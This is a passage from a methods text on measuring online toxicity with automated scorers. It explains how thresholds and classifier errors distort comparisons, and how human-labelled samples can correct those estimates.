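Thresholds can also reverse a comparison without any change in assumptions. This invented example shows how many of every 1,000 posts fall in each score range on two forums:

| Score | Forum A | Forum B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or above | 5 | 20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 | 885 | 940 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer flags 115 posts on Forum A and 60 on Forum B, so A looks nearly twice as toxic. At 0.7 the counts are 35 and 40. At 0.9 they are 5 and 20, and B looks four times as toxic. Forum A has many middling scores and Forum B has fewer but higher ones, so the ranking depends on which pattern the researcher means by a toxic forum.

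Researchers can check whether the choice of threshold changes how groups rank by plotting the share of posts that score above each possible threshold, with one curve for each group. If one curve is higher throughout, the ranking is the same at every threshold. If the curves cross, researchers should report where and explain why the construct they are measuring favors a threshold on one side of the crossing.

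In *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for checking the behaviour of language models, the choice of threshold changes which of two models looks riskier. The paper uses Detoxify to count how many of 318 prompts risk a toxic continuation. At thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, Google's Gemma-3-12B had slightly more risky prompts than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B (246 against 241 at 0.5), but at 0.8 it had fewer (227 against 230). These gaps are too small to justify ranking the models, and the broad risk categories that *BEAVER* reports stayed the same for every model. But many social-science findings rest on gaps between groups that are no larger in relative terms.

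### Ways to depend less on one threshold

Averaging the raw scores looks like a way to avoid the choice altogether. In fact it makes a particular choice, because the average score equals the share of posts above the threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

average score = ∫₀¹ (share of posts scoring above *t*) d*t*.

In an average score, thresholds between 0 and 0.1 count as much as those between 0.8 and 0.9, so differences among harmless posts can determine the result. Suppose posts scoring below 0.5 average 0.05 on Forum A and 0.10 on Forum B. Forum B then has the higher overall average, about 0.14 against 0.12. If those posts averaged 0.08 on Forum A instead, its overall average would rise to 0.15 and exceed Forum B's, although nobody would call the posts that caused the change toxic.

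Averages use all the information in the scores and avoid arbitrary jumps at the threshold, but averages of uncalibrated scores are no use for estimating prevalence. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the true prevalence was 20% and the average raw score was 0.40. Their averages of Perspective's scores were also far too high on all three platforms. Wang and colleagues made no claim about absolute levels for Truth Social and Reddit. They also ran a good check by setting every score of 0.5 or below to zero, which removes the influence of the harmless posts.

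Counting only extreme scores reduces false positives from mild or ambiguous text, but the flagged posts are then mostly openly and crudely abusive, so the study measures a narrower construct. Even among comments scoring above 0.9 in Kumar and colleagues' sample, only about half were toxic by their stricter standard. A high threshold also leaves less data to analyse. When *Blaming Across the Aisle* (2026), a study of speeches in the Danish parliament, raised the threshold for its own classifier of blame, some parties had months with no blaming sentences left.

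Researchers can suit the threshold to their own text and construct by choosing it on labelled posts from the study. This doesn't help much if the scorer separates the two classes badly. On the congressional tweets, for example, no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33. Researchers also have to decide what to optimise, and should test the chosen threshold on labelled posts they didn't use to choose it.

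For estimating prevalence, the natural choice is a threshold at which the scorer flags the same share of posts as the coders do. Wulczyn and colleagues chose such a threshold for Wikipedia. False positives and misses then cancel out in the total. In the invented collection, a middle threshold with a true-positive rate of 0.62 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 matches the coders' total exactly, flagging 3,100 toxic and 1,900 harmless posts. The next table shows the results at all three thresholds if the prevalence changed but the error rates stayed the same.

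| True prevalence | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 12.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16.2% | 8.0% | 5.9% |

The middle threshold gives the correct prevalence only when the true figure is 5%, the prevalence for which the researcher chose it. The high threshold happens to be correct at about 2%, and the low one would be correct at 44%. Choosing a threshold to match the human rate on one year's posts and then using it for a decade will therefore flatten any trend. With the middle threshold, an increase from 2% to 10% would appear as an increase from 3.2% to 8%. Matching the overall rate also doesn't correct the individual flags, of which 38% are wrong at the middle threshold when the prevalence is 5%.

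The table also shows that no threshold is best for every kind of comparison. When two groups have the same error rates,

measured difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference.

When the real rates in two groups are 5% and 10%, the measured gap is 4.1 percentage points at the low threshold and about 2.5 at the high one. The high threshold is more accurate for the relative difference. The second group's real rate is double the first's, but its measured rate is 71% higher at the high threshold and only 34% higher at the low one, because false positives raise the measured rates of both groups. The better threshold for the same posts could therefore depend on whether a study reports percentage points or ratios.

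### Findings that survive a change of threshold

Reporting results at several thresholds takes little work and shows whether a finding depends on an arbitrary cutoff. In Hua and colleagues' study of replies to candidates, the share of adversarial replies changed sevenfold between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, but a small group of users posted a large part of the adversarial replies at every threshold. At 0.7, for example, 10% of the users accounted for 35% of them. People who replied only once posted 15% of all replies and over 18% of those that scored above 0.9, so these occasional users were somewhat more hostile than their activity would suggest. These two findings about how abuse is distributed are safer than the claim that 14% of replies were adversarial.

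*Blaming Across the Aisle* refits its main models at thresholds of 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. Every effect kept its direction, most of the significant ones stayed significant, and the effects generally grew with the threshold. That growth could mean the findings are strongest for the clearest cases of blame. But relative differences would also grow if higher thresholds removed false positives, so the growth needn't reflect anything about politics.

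Random assignment gives Kalra's experiment extra protection against scoring errors. The study replaced the personalised feeds of two million randomly chosen users with random posts and compared these users with six million others. Random posts cut the number of toxic posts viewed by 27% and the number of all posts viewed by 14%. Kalra reports that the results are robust to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, some of the flagged posts are presumably harmless, but the scorer's errors can't have affected which group users were in. The errors are more likely to have hidden part of the effect. If half of the flagged posts were harmless and views of them fell by 14%, views of the toxic half must have fallen by 40% to produce the overall 27% drop.

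Researchers choose whether to report a threshold check, so published checks probably look more reassuring than a full set would. A finding can also hold at every threshold and still be wrong. If a bias raises one group's scores across the whole range, more of its texts are flagged at any threshold. For example, Nogara and colleagues' German tweets scored far higher than their English translations, so comparing the two languages at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would have shown a large and stable difference.

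Nogara and colleagues also describe a study by Czymara and colleagues (2023) of YouTube comments after terror attacks. The study used a threshold of 0.9 on Perspective's identity-attack attribute and found ethnic insults in 2.7% of the French comments and 5.4% of the German ones. Nogara and colleagues tested only the toxicity attribute, so their work doesn't show whether identity-attack scores are inflated too. If they are, repeating the comparison at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 probably wouldn't reveal it. Labelling a few hundred comments in each language could reveal it, because the researchers could then estimate the scorer's error rates for French and German separately.

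## How scoring errors change findings, and how human labels correct them

Suppose that 5% of posts are toxic in each of two groups and that a scorer flags 80% of the toxic posts in both. Its false-positive rate is 2% in the first group and 6% in the second. These invented rates give the following flagged shares:

- First group: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%
- Second group: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 9.7%

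A researcher would report that the second group is 64% more toxic than the first, although the whole gap of 3.8 percentage points comes from scoring error. The scorer's accuracy gives little warning, since it is about 97% for the first group's posts and 93% for the second's. Collecting more posts makes the problem worse, because the gap is about three times its standard error with 1,000 posts per group and about ten times with 10,000. Errors can also reverse a ranking. If only 3% of the second group's posts were toxic, the scorer would still flag 8.2% of that group's posts and rank it as more toxic than the first.

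### When errors shrink an effect and when they create one

Scoring errors can hide a real effect or create a false one, a problem statisticians call misclassification bias. Many researchers expect errors only to hide effects, because errors only shrink a measured difference when the error rates are the same in every group. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, point out that this is true of random errors in a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable, but not in general.

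One study tested Perspective on 448,000 news comments from the Civil Comments data. Raters had labelled each comment for toxicity and for whether it disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, and the data also recorded each comment's likes. Perspective did very well, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But it too often flagged comments that disclosed an identity as toxic, as expected of a scorer that gives higher scores to identity words. The correlation between its errors and identity disclosure was only 0.12.

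Although Perspective was accurate, its errors changed the answers to two research questions. When the team used likes and identity disclosure to predict toxicity, Perspective's labels produced a false discovery, a small negative effect of likes that was not detectable with the human labels. When they used likes and toxicity to predict identity disclosure, Perspective's labels hid a direct relationship between likes and disclosure.

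Even random errors can create a false effect when toxicity is a control variable. In another invented example, toxic comments get two likes on average and harmless ones get six. Comments that mention race are toxic more often, but mentioning race has no effect of its own on likes. The scorer detects 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whether or not they mention race.

| | Mentions race | Doesn't mention race |
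| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic share, all comments | 30% | 10% |
| Toxic share, unflagged comments | 12% | 3% |
| Average likes, unflagged comments | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Toxic share, flagged comments | 86% | 61% |
| Average likes, flagged comments | 2.6 | 3.6 |

A researcher who controls for toxicity by comparing flagged comments only with other flagged comments, and unflagged only with unflagged, would conclude that readers penalise comments for mentioning race. The flags remove only part of the difference in toxicity, so the regression estimate for mentioning race includes the rest.

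Errors that depend on another variable in the analysis can bias a result in any direction. In one simulation by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the wrong sign.

Few researchers have dealt with the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers, and 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall. Only 19% said the classifier had mislabelled texts, and only one study corrected for it. The sample came from four earlier reviews, so it indicates common practice but does not include every such study. It covers many subjects besides toxicity, though nothing in it suggests that toxicity research was an exception.

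### Perspective and the length of conversations

In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, one of the largest studies to use Perspective, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) scored about 500 million comments from eight platforms, going back to Usenet discussions of 1989. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6. In almost every dataset, longer conversations had a larger share of toxic comments, but toxicity didn't escalate as a conversation went on. When they split long threads into equal stretches, the toxic share stayed about the same from beginning to end.

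They checked these findings with a threshold of 0.5 and with two other classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, which a European research project developed to detect hate speech. They had no human labels for the comments. For Usenet, they also tested whether Perspective might have missed abuse in outdated language, by randomly relabelling unflagged comments as toxic, each with the same probability. This test can't reveal errors that create a trend, because missing the same proportion of toxic comments everywhere only flattens one. Perspective could create a false trend if its error rates differed between short and long conversations.

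In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) re-examined such findings using 1.25 million Civil Comments posts in about 271,000 reply threads. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, which made 7.6% of comments toxic. They then calculated the same trends from the human labels, seven language models and seven older classifiers. They used Detoxify instead of Perspective because Perspective had stopped accepting new users.

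### How language models created a trend

In the human labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth, but in labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, it rises by 0.93 points per level. (A comment that starts a thread has depth 0, a reply to it has depth 1, and so on.)

Most of the false rise came from the word "you". Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table shows how often Haiku and Sonnet 5.5, a larger Claude model, flagged comments that the raters considered harmless.

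| | No second-person words | Four or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human rater, judged against the others | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Sonnet | 17% | 52% |

People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are answering someone. A second-person word appears in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. A model that flags comments containing "you" too often will therefore flag deep replies too often.

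To test whether the word "you" was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in 24,116 comments and had the models label the comments again. This removed 67% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the human trend, and 73% of the difference for Sonnet. The edited sentences were sometimes odd, and people did not rate them, so the original human labels may not fit all of them. But the reverse edit also changed the labels, raising the share of harmless deep replies that Haiku flagged from 10% to 15%.

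The models probably aren't detecting subtle hostility that raters missed. Among comments that no rater voted toxic, Haiku still flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. Raters who saw the preceding comment also didn't report a rise in toxicity with depth.

Obvious remedies did not eliminate the false rise. Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, nearly three times as many as the raters, so Yue and Vance also asked it to rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only the top 7.6%. A smaller false rise remained. The rise grew when they told Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic, showed it the preceding comment, or let it reason at length before answering.

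The problem was smaller for the five open models. When they flagged as many comments as the raters did, four of them still distorted the trend upwards by about 0.2 to 0.3 points per level, but Google's Gemma 3 didn't. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku also flagged "you" too often. But when it was asked about hate speech or personal attacks, depending on which the human labels covered, it didn't turn a falling trend into a rising one. On Gab, hate speech fell by 1.95 points per level in the human labels and by 1.01 in Haiku's. The Claude models were the only commercial language models tested, so others may not have this bias to the same degree.

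### What Detoxify and the older classifiers found

The older classifiers made different errors, and none produced a rise with reply depth like Haiku's. The table gives results for the two that Avalle and colleagues used as checks, first at their usual settings and then at a threshold that flags as many comments as the raters did. The last column shows how many times as likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic.

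| Labels | Comments flagged | Change per reply level (points) | Change when an article's comment section doubles in size (points) | Risk ratio for replies to toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 7.6% | −0.12 | +0.32 | 2.39 |
| Detoxify, usual threshold (0.6) | 3.8% | −0.04 | +0.15 | 3.44 |
| Detoxify, raters' flag rate | 7.6% | +0.01 | +0.32 | 2.70 |
| IMSYPP, usual setting | 37.3% | −0.81 | +1.58 | 1.72 |
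| IMSYPP, raters' flag rate | 7.6% | −0.50 | +0.34 | 2.47 |

In the fourth column, larger comment sections were more toxic according to the raters and both classifiers, which supports the direction of Avalle and colleagues' main finding. The size of the effect is less clear, because the two classifiers' estimates differ by a factor of ten at their usual settings. Most of that difference comes from how many comments each classifier flags, and it disappears when they flag the same share.

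Detoxify exaggerated how strongly toxic comments attract toxic replies, partly because it behaves like a stricter panel of raters. When Yue and Vance required 60% of raters, instead of half, to call a comment toxic, the risk ratio from human labels rose to about the level the classifiers gave at the raters' flag rate. Detoxify's false positives also cluster. At a threshold of 0.6, it was four times as likely to flag a harmless reply if it had also flagged the harmless comment above it, compared with 1.4 times for a single human rater.

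Detoxify also flagged "you" too often, but its false-positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 8.4%, too little to create a trend. This is mildly reassuring about older studies of reply depth, though the result doesn't test Perspective itself and covers only English comments from news sites.

Scoring errors also affected comparisons between communities. In 74 pairs of news sites, one site was clearly more toxic than the other according to the human labels. Haiku reversed the order in 16 of those pairs, one of the hate speech classifiers in 19, and Detoxify's "unbiased" version in one. That version had the advantage of training on the same raters' labels.

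### Splitting a measured effect into its parts

Yue and Vance prove that any measured difference or linear trend is the sum of three parts:

measured effect = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true effect + false-positive term + true-positive term.

The first part is the true effect after ordinary shrinkage. The false-positive term measures whether the scorer flags harmless comments more often in one place than another, and the true-positive term does the same for toxic comments. Both terms are zero if the scorer's errors are unrelated to what the study compares.

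In the two-group example, the true effect is zero and recall is the same in both groups, so only the false-positive term is left. It equals the share of harmless posts times the difference in false-positive rates, or 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points. For Haiku and reply depth, the published figures imply that the three terms are roughly −0.06, +0.95 and +0.04 points per level, so nearly all of the rise comes from false positives.

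A researcher can check for this by measuring the effect among comments that coders found harmless. The scorer's flags on those comments are all mistakes, so they should show no trend. Haiku's flags rose by 1.02 points per level among harmless comments, compared with 0.01 for a single human rater and 0.02 for Detoxify at a threshold of 0.6. Yue and Vance call this measure a placebo statistic, after medical trials in which a dummy pill should have no effect. A small trend doesn't prove a fault, since comments that most raters call harmless can still differ in how many raters objected. Comparing the scorer with a single rater helps to judge whether such differences explain the trend.

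### Why high agreement doesn't certify a finding

Overall agreement can't reveal these errors, because it counts mistakes without recording where they occur. For example, a scorer might be applied to 10,000 comments, half from each of two parties, where 5% of each party's comments are toxic. If it misses 50 toxic comments and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, its accuracy is 99% and its kappa is 0.89. If both kinds of error are spread evenly between the parties, the scorer flags 5% of each party's comments. If all the misses are in one party and all the false positives are in the other, it flags 4% and 6%. The second party then looks 50% more toxic than the first, even though kappa is the same in both cases.

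Yue and Vance calculated the full range of trends possible when a scorer is applied to their news comments. A scorer that flagged 7.6% of comments and had a kappa of 0.9 could produce a trend anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per reply level. With a kappa of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12 points.

These are worst cases, and real scorers' errors are not distributed in such a damaging way. On six of the seven datasets tested, scorers that agreed better with people usually distorted the depth trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. High agreement is therefore good evidence that a scorer is worth using, but it is a poor way to choose between similar candidates. Of the seven language models, the two that agreed best with the raters at the raters' flag rate distorted the depth trend most.

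Correcting for overall error rates can make a comparison worse. Applying the formula for correcting a single prevalence to the two groups, with their pooled false-positive rate of 4%, changes their measured rates from 5.9% and 9.7% to 2.5% and 7.5%, so the second group looks three times as toxic as the first. The same correction raised Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because undoing the shrinkage of real differences also magnified false ones. With each group's own error rates, the formula gives the right answer of 5% for both groups. But many studies compare people by age, date or thread position as well as party, and can't estimate separate error rates for every combination.

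### Correcting an average with a random sample

A simpler approach is to measure the scorer's net error on a random sample and add it back. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this estimator:

corrected average = mean predicted label in all posts + mean of (human label − predicted label) in the labelled sample.

Survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the difference estimator. The predicted label can be a flag (1 or 0) or a raw score, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold. The method works even if the scorer is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, as long as the labelled posts are a random sample of the posts in the study, the scorer wasn't trained on them, and the human labels are correct.

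The next table shows the estimator's results for the two groups. Each group has 100,000 posts, and coders label a random 1,000 of them. Each sample contains exactly the expected number of errors. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged share, all posts | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Toxic posts missed in the sample | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless posts flagged in the sample | 19 | 57 |
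| Mean of (human − predicted) | −0.9 points | −4.7 points |
| Corrected toxicity | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Margin of error, human labels alone | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Margin of error, corrected | ±1.1 points | ±1.6 points |

The false gap has gone. But in the second group the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 1,000 human labels alone. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (predicted − human) / *n* + variance of predicted / *N*),

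where *n* is the number of labelled posts and *N* the number of all posts. If the scorer makes many errors, the first variance is larger than the variance of the human labels themselves.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the scorer. For an average, the estimate becomes

mean human label in the sample + *λ* × (mean predicted label in all posts − mean predicted label in the sample).

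Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the scorer's output. In the example, the best weights are about 0.67 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, which reduce the margins of error to 0.9 and 1.1 points.

Even with millions of scored posts, the number of human labels still limits what a study can detect. To measure the difference between the two groups to within half a point, a researcher would need about 8,600 labels per group with the scorer, compared with about 14,600 without it.

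### Correcting a regression

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to medians and regression coefficients. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, which makes a similar correction for regressions in which toxicity is the outcome. This method also lets researchers choose which posts are more likely to enter the labelled sample.

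The researcher needs the scorer's output and the explanatory variables for every post, plus human labels for the sample. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the other information. To avoid overfitting, the researcher splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the rest. Every post then gets a corrected outcome:

corrected outcome = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of being sampled.

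The second term applies only to labelled posts. Suppose a post has a predicted label of 0.3 and had a 1% chance of being sampled. If coders didn't label it, its corrected outcome is 0.3. If they labelled it toxic, the outcome is 0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3. Each labelled post stands for 99 others like it, so 70.3 isn't a meaningful score for that post alone, but the errors cancel out on average. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected outcomes.

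The method requires every post to have had a known, non-zero chance of being labelled. A sample that is half flagged and half unflagged, like Shafin and Ahmed's, could meet this requirement, because the two probabilities can be calculated from the number of posts in each half. A sample of posts that coders happened to find interesting could not meet it. The whole collection must also be available when sampling starts.

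Egami and colleagues show that the correction matters even for accurate classifiers. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on 500 texts labelled for toxicity, an open language model from Google was right 57% of the time, and using its labels directly gave a prevalence that was off by 35 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 human labels removed the bias. But because the model was so inaccurate, adding it to those human labels barely reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points to 4.9.

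Neither the two-regression example with likes nor the example with race fits this method completely, because toxicity is sometimes an explanatory variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose maximum likelihood adjustment, which works in both positions. It combines the regression of interest with an error model, which describes how the chance of a flag depends on the human label and on the other variables. For an unlabelled post, the method considers both possibilities, toxic and harmless, and weights each by its probability. When toxicity is the outcome, the calculation for a flagged post is

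P(flag) = P(toxic) × P(flag | toxic) + P(harmless) × P(flag | harmless),

where all four probabilities on the right can vary with the explanatory variables. When toxicity is an explanatory variable, the researcher must also model how common it is. The computer then finds the coefficients and error rates that make all the flags and human labels most probable together.

Unlike the sampling-based methods, this more flexible approach requires a correct error model. If a scorer flags harmless posts by young men more often than other people's, but the error model includes age and not gender, some of the bias remains.

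Simulations compared four corrections on 1,000 to 10,000 texts, with 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were right about 73% of the time. Only the new method, maximum likelihood adjustment, produced estimates that approached the true value in all four situations tested. Another correction, which used only summary error rates such as precision and recall, failed in all four, which is another reason not to rely on published accuracy figures. With few labels, the new method's confidence intervals were sometimes inaccurate when toxicity was the outcome. In the hardest situation, it performed much better than human labels alone only when the collection was large. In the Perspective example, it corrected both findings using 10,000 of the 448,000 human labels.

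TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise trying the analysis on the human labels first. If the labels are enough to answer the question, the researcher doesn't need a scorer. Researchers who do need one can also apply these correction methods to stored Perspective scores after the API closes.

### Choosing which comments to label

A uniform random sample is inefficient for studying conversations. A few very deep replies can strongly affect an estimated trend across reply depth, and a sample of several hundred comments may include hardly any of them. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, focuses human labeling on the comments that most affect the estimate.

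It starts with scores from the scorer and from other cheap classifiers, and human labels for a small pilot sample. From these, a model estimates each comment's probability *p* of being toxic. The researcher then samples comments in four waves and updates the model after each, with a chance of selection roughly proportional to

|influence on the trend| × √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

A comment with three times the influence is three times as likely to be sampled. A comment with *p* = 0.5 is 3.6 times as likely to be sampled as one with *p* = 0.02, because its label is harder to predict. Every comment has some chance of selection. The final estimate has the same form as in design-based supervised learning. It adds the predictions for all comments to the prediction errors in the labelled sample, with each error divided by that comment's probability of selection.

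For averages and linear trends, the estimate is unbiased however bad the scorer is, since the researcher knows the selection probabilities. These are the typical margins of error for the depth trend in news comments:

| Human labels | Margin of error (points per level) | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | ±1.34 | Too wide to rule out Haiku's rise |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 | Rules out Haiku's rise |
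| 8,000 | ±0.16 | Can't distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend |

With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals were typically three-quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning with a uniform sample, a method that would need nearly 1.8 times as many labels to match them. The difference in reliability was clearest with only 250 labels, when Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value in about 95% of simulated studies, compared with 89% for *PPI++*. The lowest coverage for *PPI++* was 55%. Its coverage fell short mainly for trends in conversation length, where the few comments in short threads carry most of the weight.

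These results are promising, but they come from the method's developers, who tested it on datasets that they had also used to choose its settings. Studying whether toxic comments attract toxic replies also takes many more labels. Researchers must label both the comment and its reply, because they can't use labels on unrelated comments to estimate how often the two are toxic together. In the news comments, detecting a scorer's error in that relationship usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels or more.

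### When the human labels are also wrong

All of these corrections move the result towards the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels affect it too. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured the effect of such mistakes using the roughly 116,000 Wikipedia comments in Wulczyn and colleagues' dataset. They treated the labels from one panel of the original raters as correct, and used other raters as the coders in a simulated study of whether logged-in users make fewer personal attacks.

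According to the reference panel's labels, the odds that a comment was an attack were about a quarter as high for logged-in users as for others, a log-odds coefficient of −1.42. A simple text classifier without correction gave about −1.03. Design-based supervised learning with two coders' combined labels gave −1.09, and none of its confidence intervals in 200 simulated studies contained −1.42. Combining the labels helped so little because the two coders tended to make the same mistakes on difficult comments.

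Chew and Williams' solution is to have experts re-judge some of the comments that coders labelled. The expert judgements correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels are then used to correct for the scorer's errors. In the Wikipedia test, coders labelled 10% of the comments, and the reference panel's judgement was used in place of an expert's for a quarter of those, or about 2,900 comments. The average estimate was almost exactly right, and 97.5% of the intervals contained the reference value.

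They suggest labelling 10% to 20% of a collection and sending 10% to 25% of those labels to an expert. Experts should see more of the comments on which coders disagree, but also some on which coders agree, or the experts will never find the mistakes that coders share. This method does not correct the experts' own errors. At these percentages, a collection of a million posts would need at least 100,000 labels, so the method suits smaller collections better.

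The estimate also depends on how many raters label each comment. In Yue and Vance's news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 1.63 times as likely to be toxic when one rater judged each comment, 2.10 times with the majority vote of three raters, and 2.39 times with all the available raters. Random disagreement among raters weakens the association, just as a scorer's random errors do. Two teams could therefore correct the same Perspective scores properly and still publish different results because one used more raters per comment.

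## What to establish before using a scorer as a measure

Human labels can correct a scorer's mistakes only if they measure the concept being studied, so validation has to begin before anyone scores a post. A hypothetical study might ask whether women on local councils receive more incivility online than men. The researcher has 200,000 replies to councillors' posts, half to women and half to men, and hopes to score them all.

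### Define the construct, then look for a scorer

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement in political science into four levels, from the most abstract to the most concrete. In a study of incivility, the background concept covers everything people mean by the word, and the systematised concept is the study's construct. The indicators are the procedures that produce scores, and the fourth level is the scores themselves. Whether incivility should include sarcasm is a dispute about the background concept. No test of a scorer can settle it, so the researcher has to decide and record the decision with reasons.

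Adcock and Collier want more than a one-sentence definition of a construct. They also want an account of its parts and of how it differs from related constructs. Jigsaw never gave such an account for Perspective. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw defined each attribute in a sentence, without explaining how insult, threat and the others relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete. A circular definition is worse still. The scoring guide in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) gives "toxicity is whatever the Perspective API labels as toxic" as an example of a weak definition.

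Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, proposes splitting a construct into components, asking about each one separately, requiring words from the text as evidence, and combining the answers by a stated rule. Pita designed this for language models, but human coders can use it too. For the councillors, the questions could be:

- Does the reply contain hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous language?
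- Is that language aimed at the councillor?
- Does the writer mean it, as opposed to quoting someone else?

A reply counts as uncivil only if the coders answer yes to every question about it. When a scorer later disagrees with the coders, their answers help explain why.

### Check that the attribute fits the definition

The researcher then compares the definition with the question the scorer's raters answered. Jigsaw's raters did not judge whom a comment was aimed at, so no Perspective attribute covers the second question in the list. The researcher can narrow the claim to "rude replies in councillors' threads" or have people code whom each reply is aimed at.

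*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) divides construct validity into seven aspects. The checks in the last column show how each could apply to the councillors.

| Aspect | Question | A possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Read 50 replies from across the score range |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Score examples of every kind of incivility in the codebook |
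| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already shown to be valid? | Compare scores with careful human coding |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | See whether scores for civil replies rise with swearing or identity words |
| Predictive | Is it related to relevant facts outside the measure? | Compare scores with councillors' own reports of abuse |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-established findings? | See whether bitter local disputes raise the scores |
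| Consequential | What follows from using it? | Ask who would lose out if a council allocated security by score |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a scorer doesn't pass or fail as a whole. They warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false security, which is a risk when researchers check Perspective against Detoxify. They also call for test-retest reliability, meaning that unchanged text should get the same score a month later.

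In *ValiTex*, Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) organise much the same evidence as a checklist. Substantive evidence covers the theory behind the measure, structural evidence covers the model and its output, and external evidence compares the results with independent information. They mark each step as recommended or optional and ask researchers to justify skipping any recommended step. *ValiText* (Birkenmaier, 2024) offers a tutorial on carrying out and documenting the steps.

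Birkenmaier and colleagues leave out closed services such as Perspective because their owners can change them without anyone noticing. This is a strong argument about reproducibility but a weaker one about validity, since a researcher who labels a random sample can estimate and correct a closed scorer's errors just as they can an open one's.

### Label a random sample of the study's own posts

Published accuracy figures can't replace labels from the study's own data. Adcock and Collier point out that evidence supporting an interpretation of a score in one context doesn't make that interpretation valid in another.

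Researchers first need to check how their texts were collected. In *Grounding the Comparative Turn in Communications*, Lind, Schoonvelde and colleagues consider repeating an American study of uncivil news comments in several countries. The original researchers had every comment on New York Times coverage, including those that moderators had removed, and few other outlets would grant such access. A country whose newspapers had already deleted their worst comments would look more civil even with a perfect scorer. Lind and colleagues add that translated search terms can retrieve different kinds of material. For example, profanity is often sexual in Russian and faecal in German.

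To decide how many replies to label, the researcher starts with recall, because only toxic replies count towards it. ("Toxic" here means that the coders judged the reply uncivil under the study's definition.) If 5% of replies are toxic, finding 100 of them takes

100 / 0.05 = 2,000 random replies

on average. Chance could easily make the number found anything from 81 to 119. To be 95% sure of finding at least 100, the researcher should plan for about 2,350. At 15 seconds a reply, 2,000 labels take each coder a little over eight hours.

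If the scorer flags 80 of the 100 toxic replies, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. That is precise enough to tell a decent scorer from a bad one, but not to tell a recall of 80% from one of 85%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 250 toxic replies, which would require a random sample of about 5,000.

Researchers can find more toxic replies with the same number of labels by oversampling high-scoring replies, but they must then weight the results. With 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the scorer flags 11,800 of the 200,000 replies. The table compares 2,000 random labels with 2,000 labels split between flagged and unflagged replies. The figures in brackets are approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points.

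| | 2,000 random replies | 600 flagged and 1,400 unflagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic replies found | 100 | 422 |
| Recall without weights | 80% | 96% |
| Recall with weights | 80% (±8) | 80% (±8) |
| Precision | 68% (±8) | 68% (±4) |

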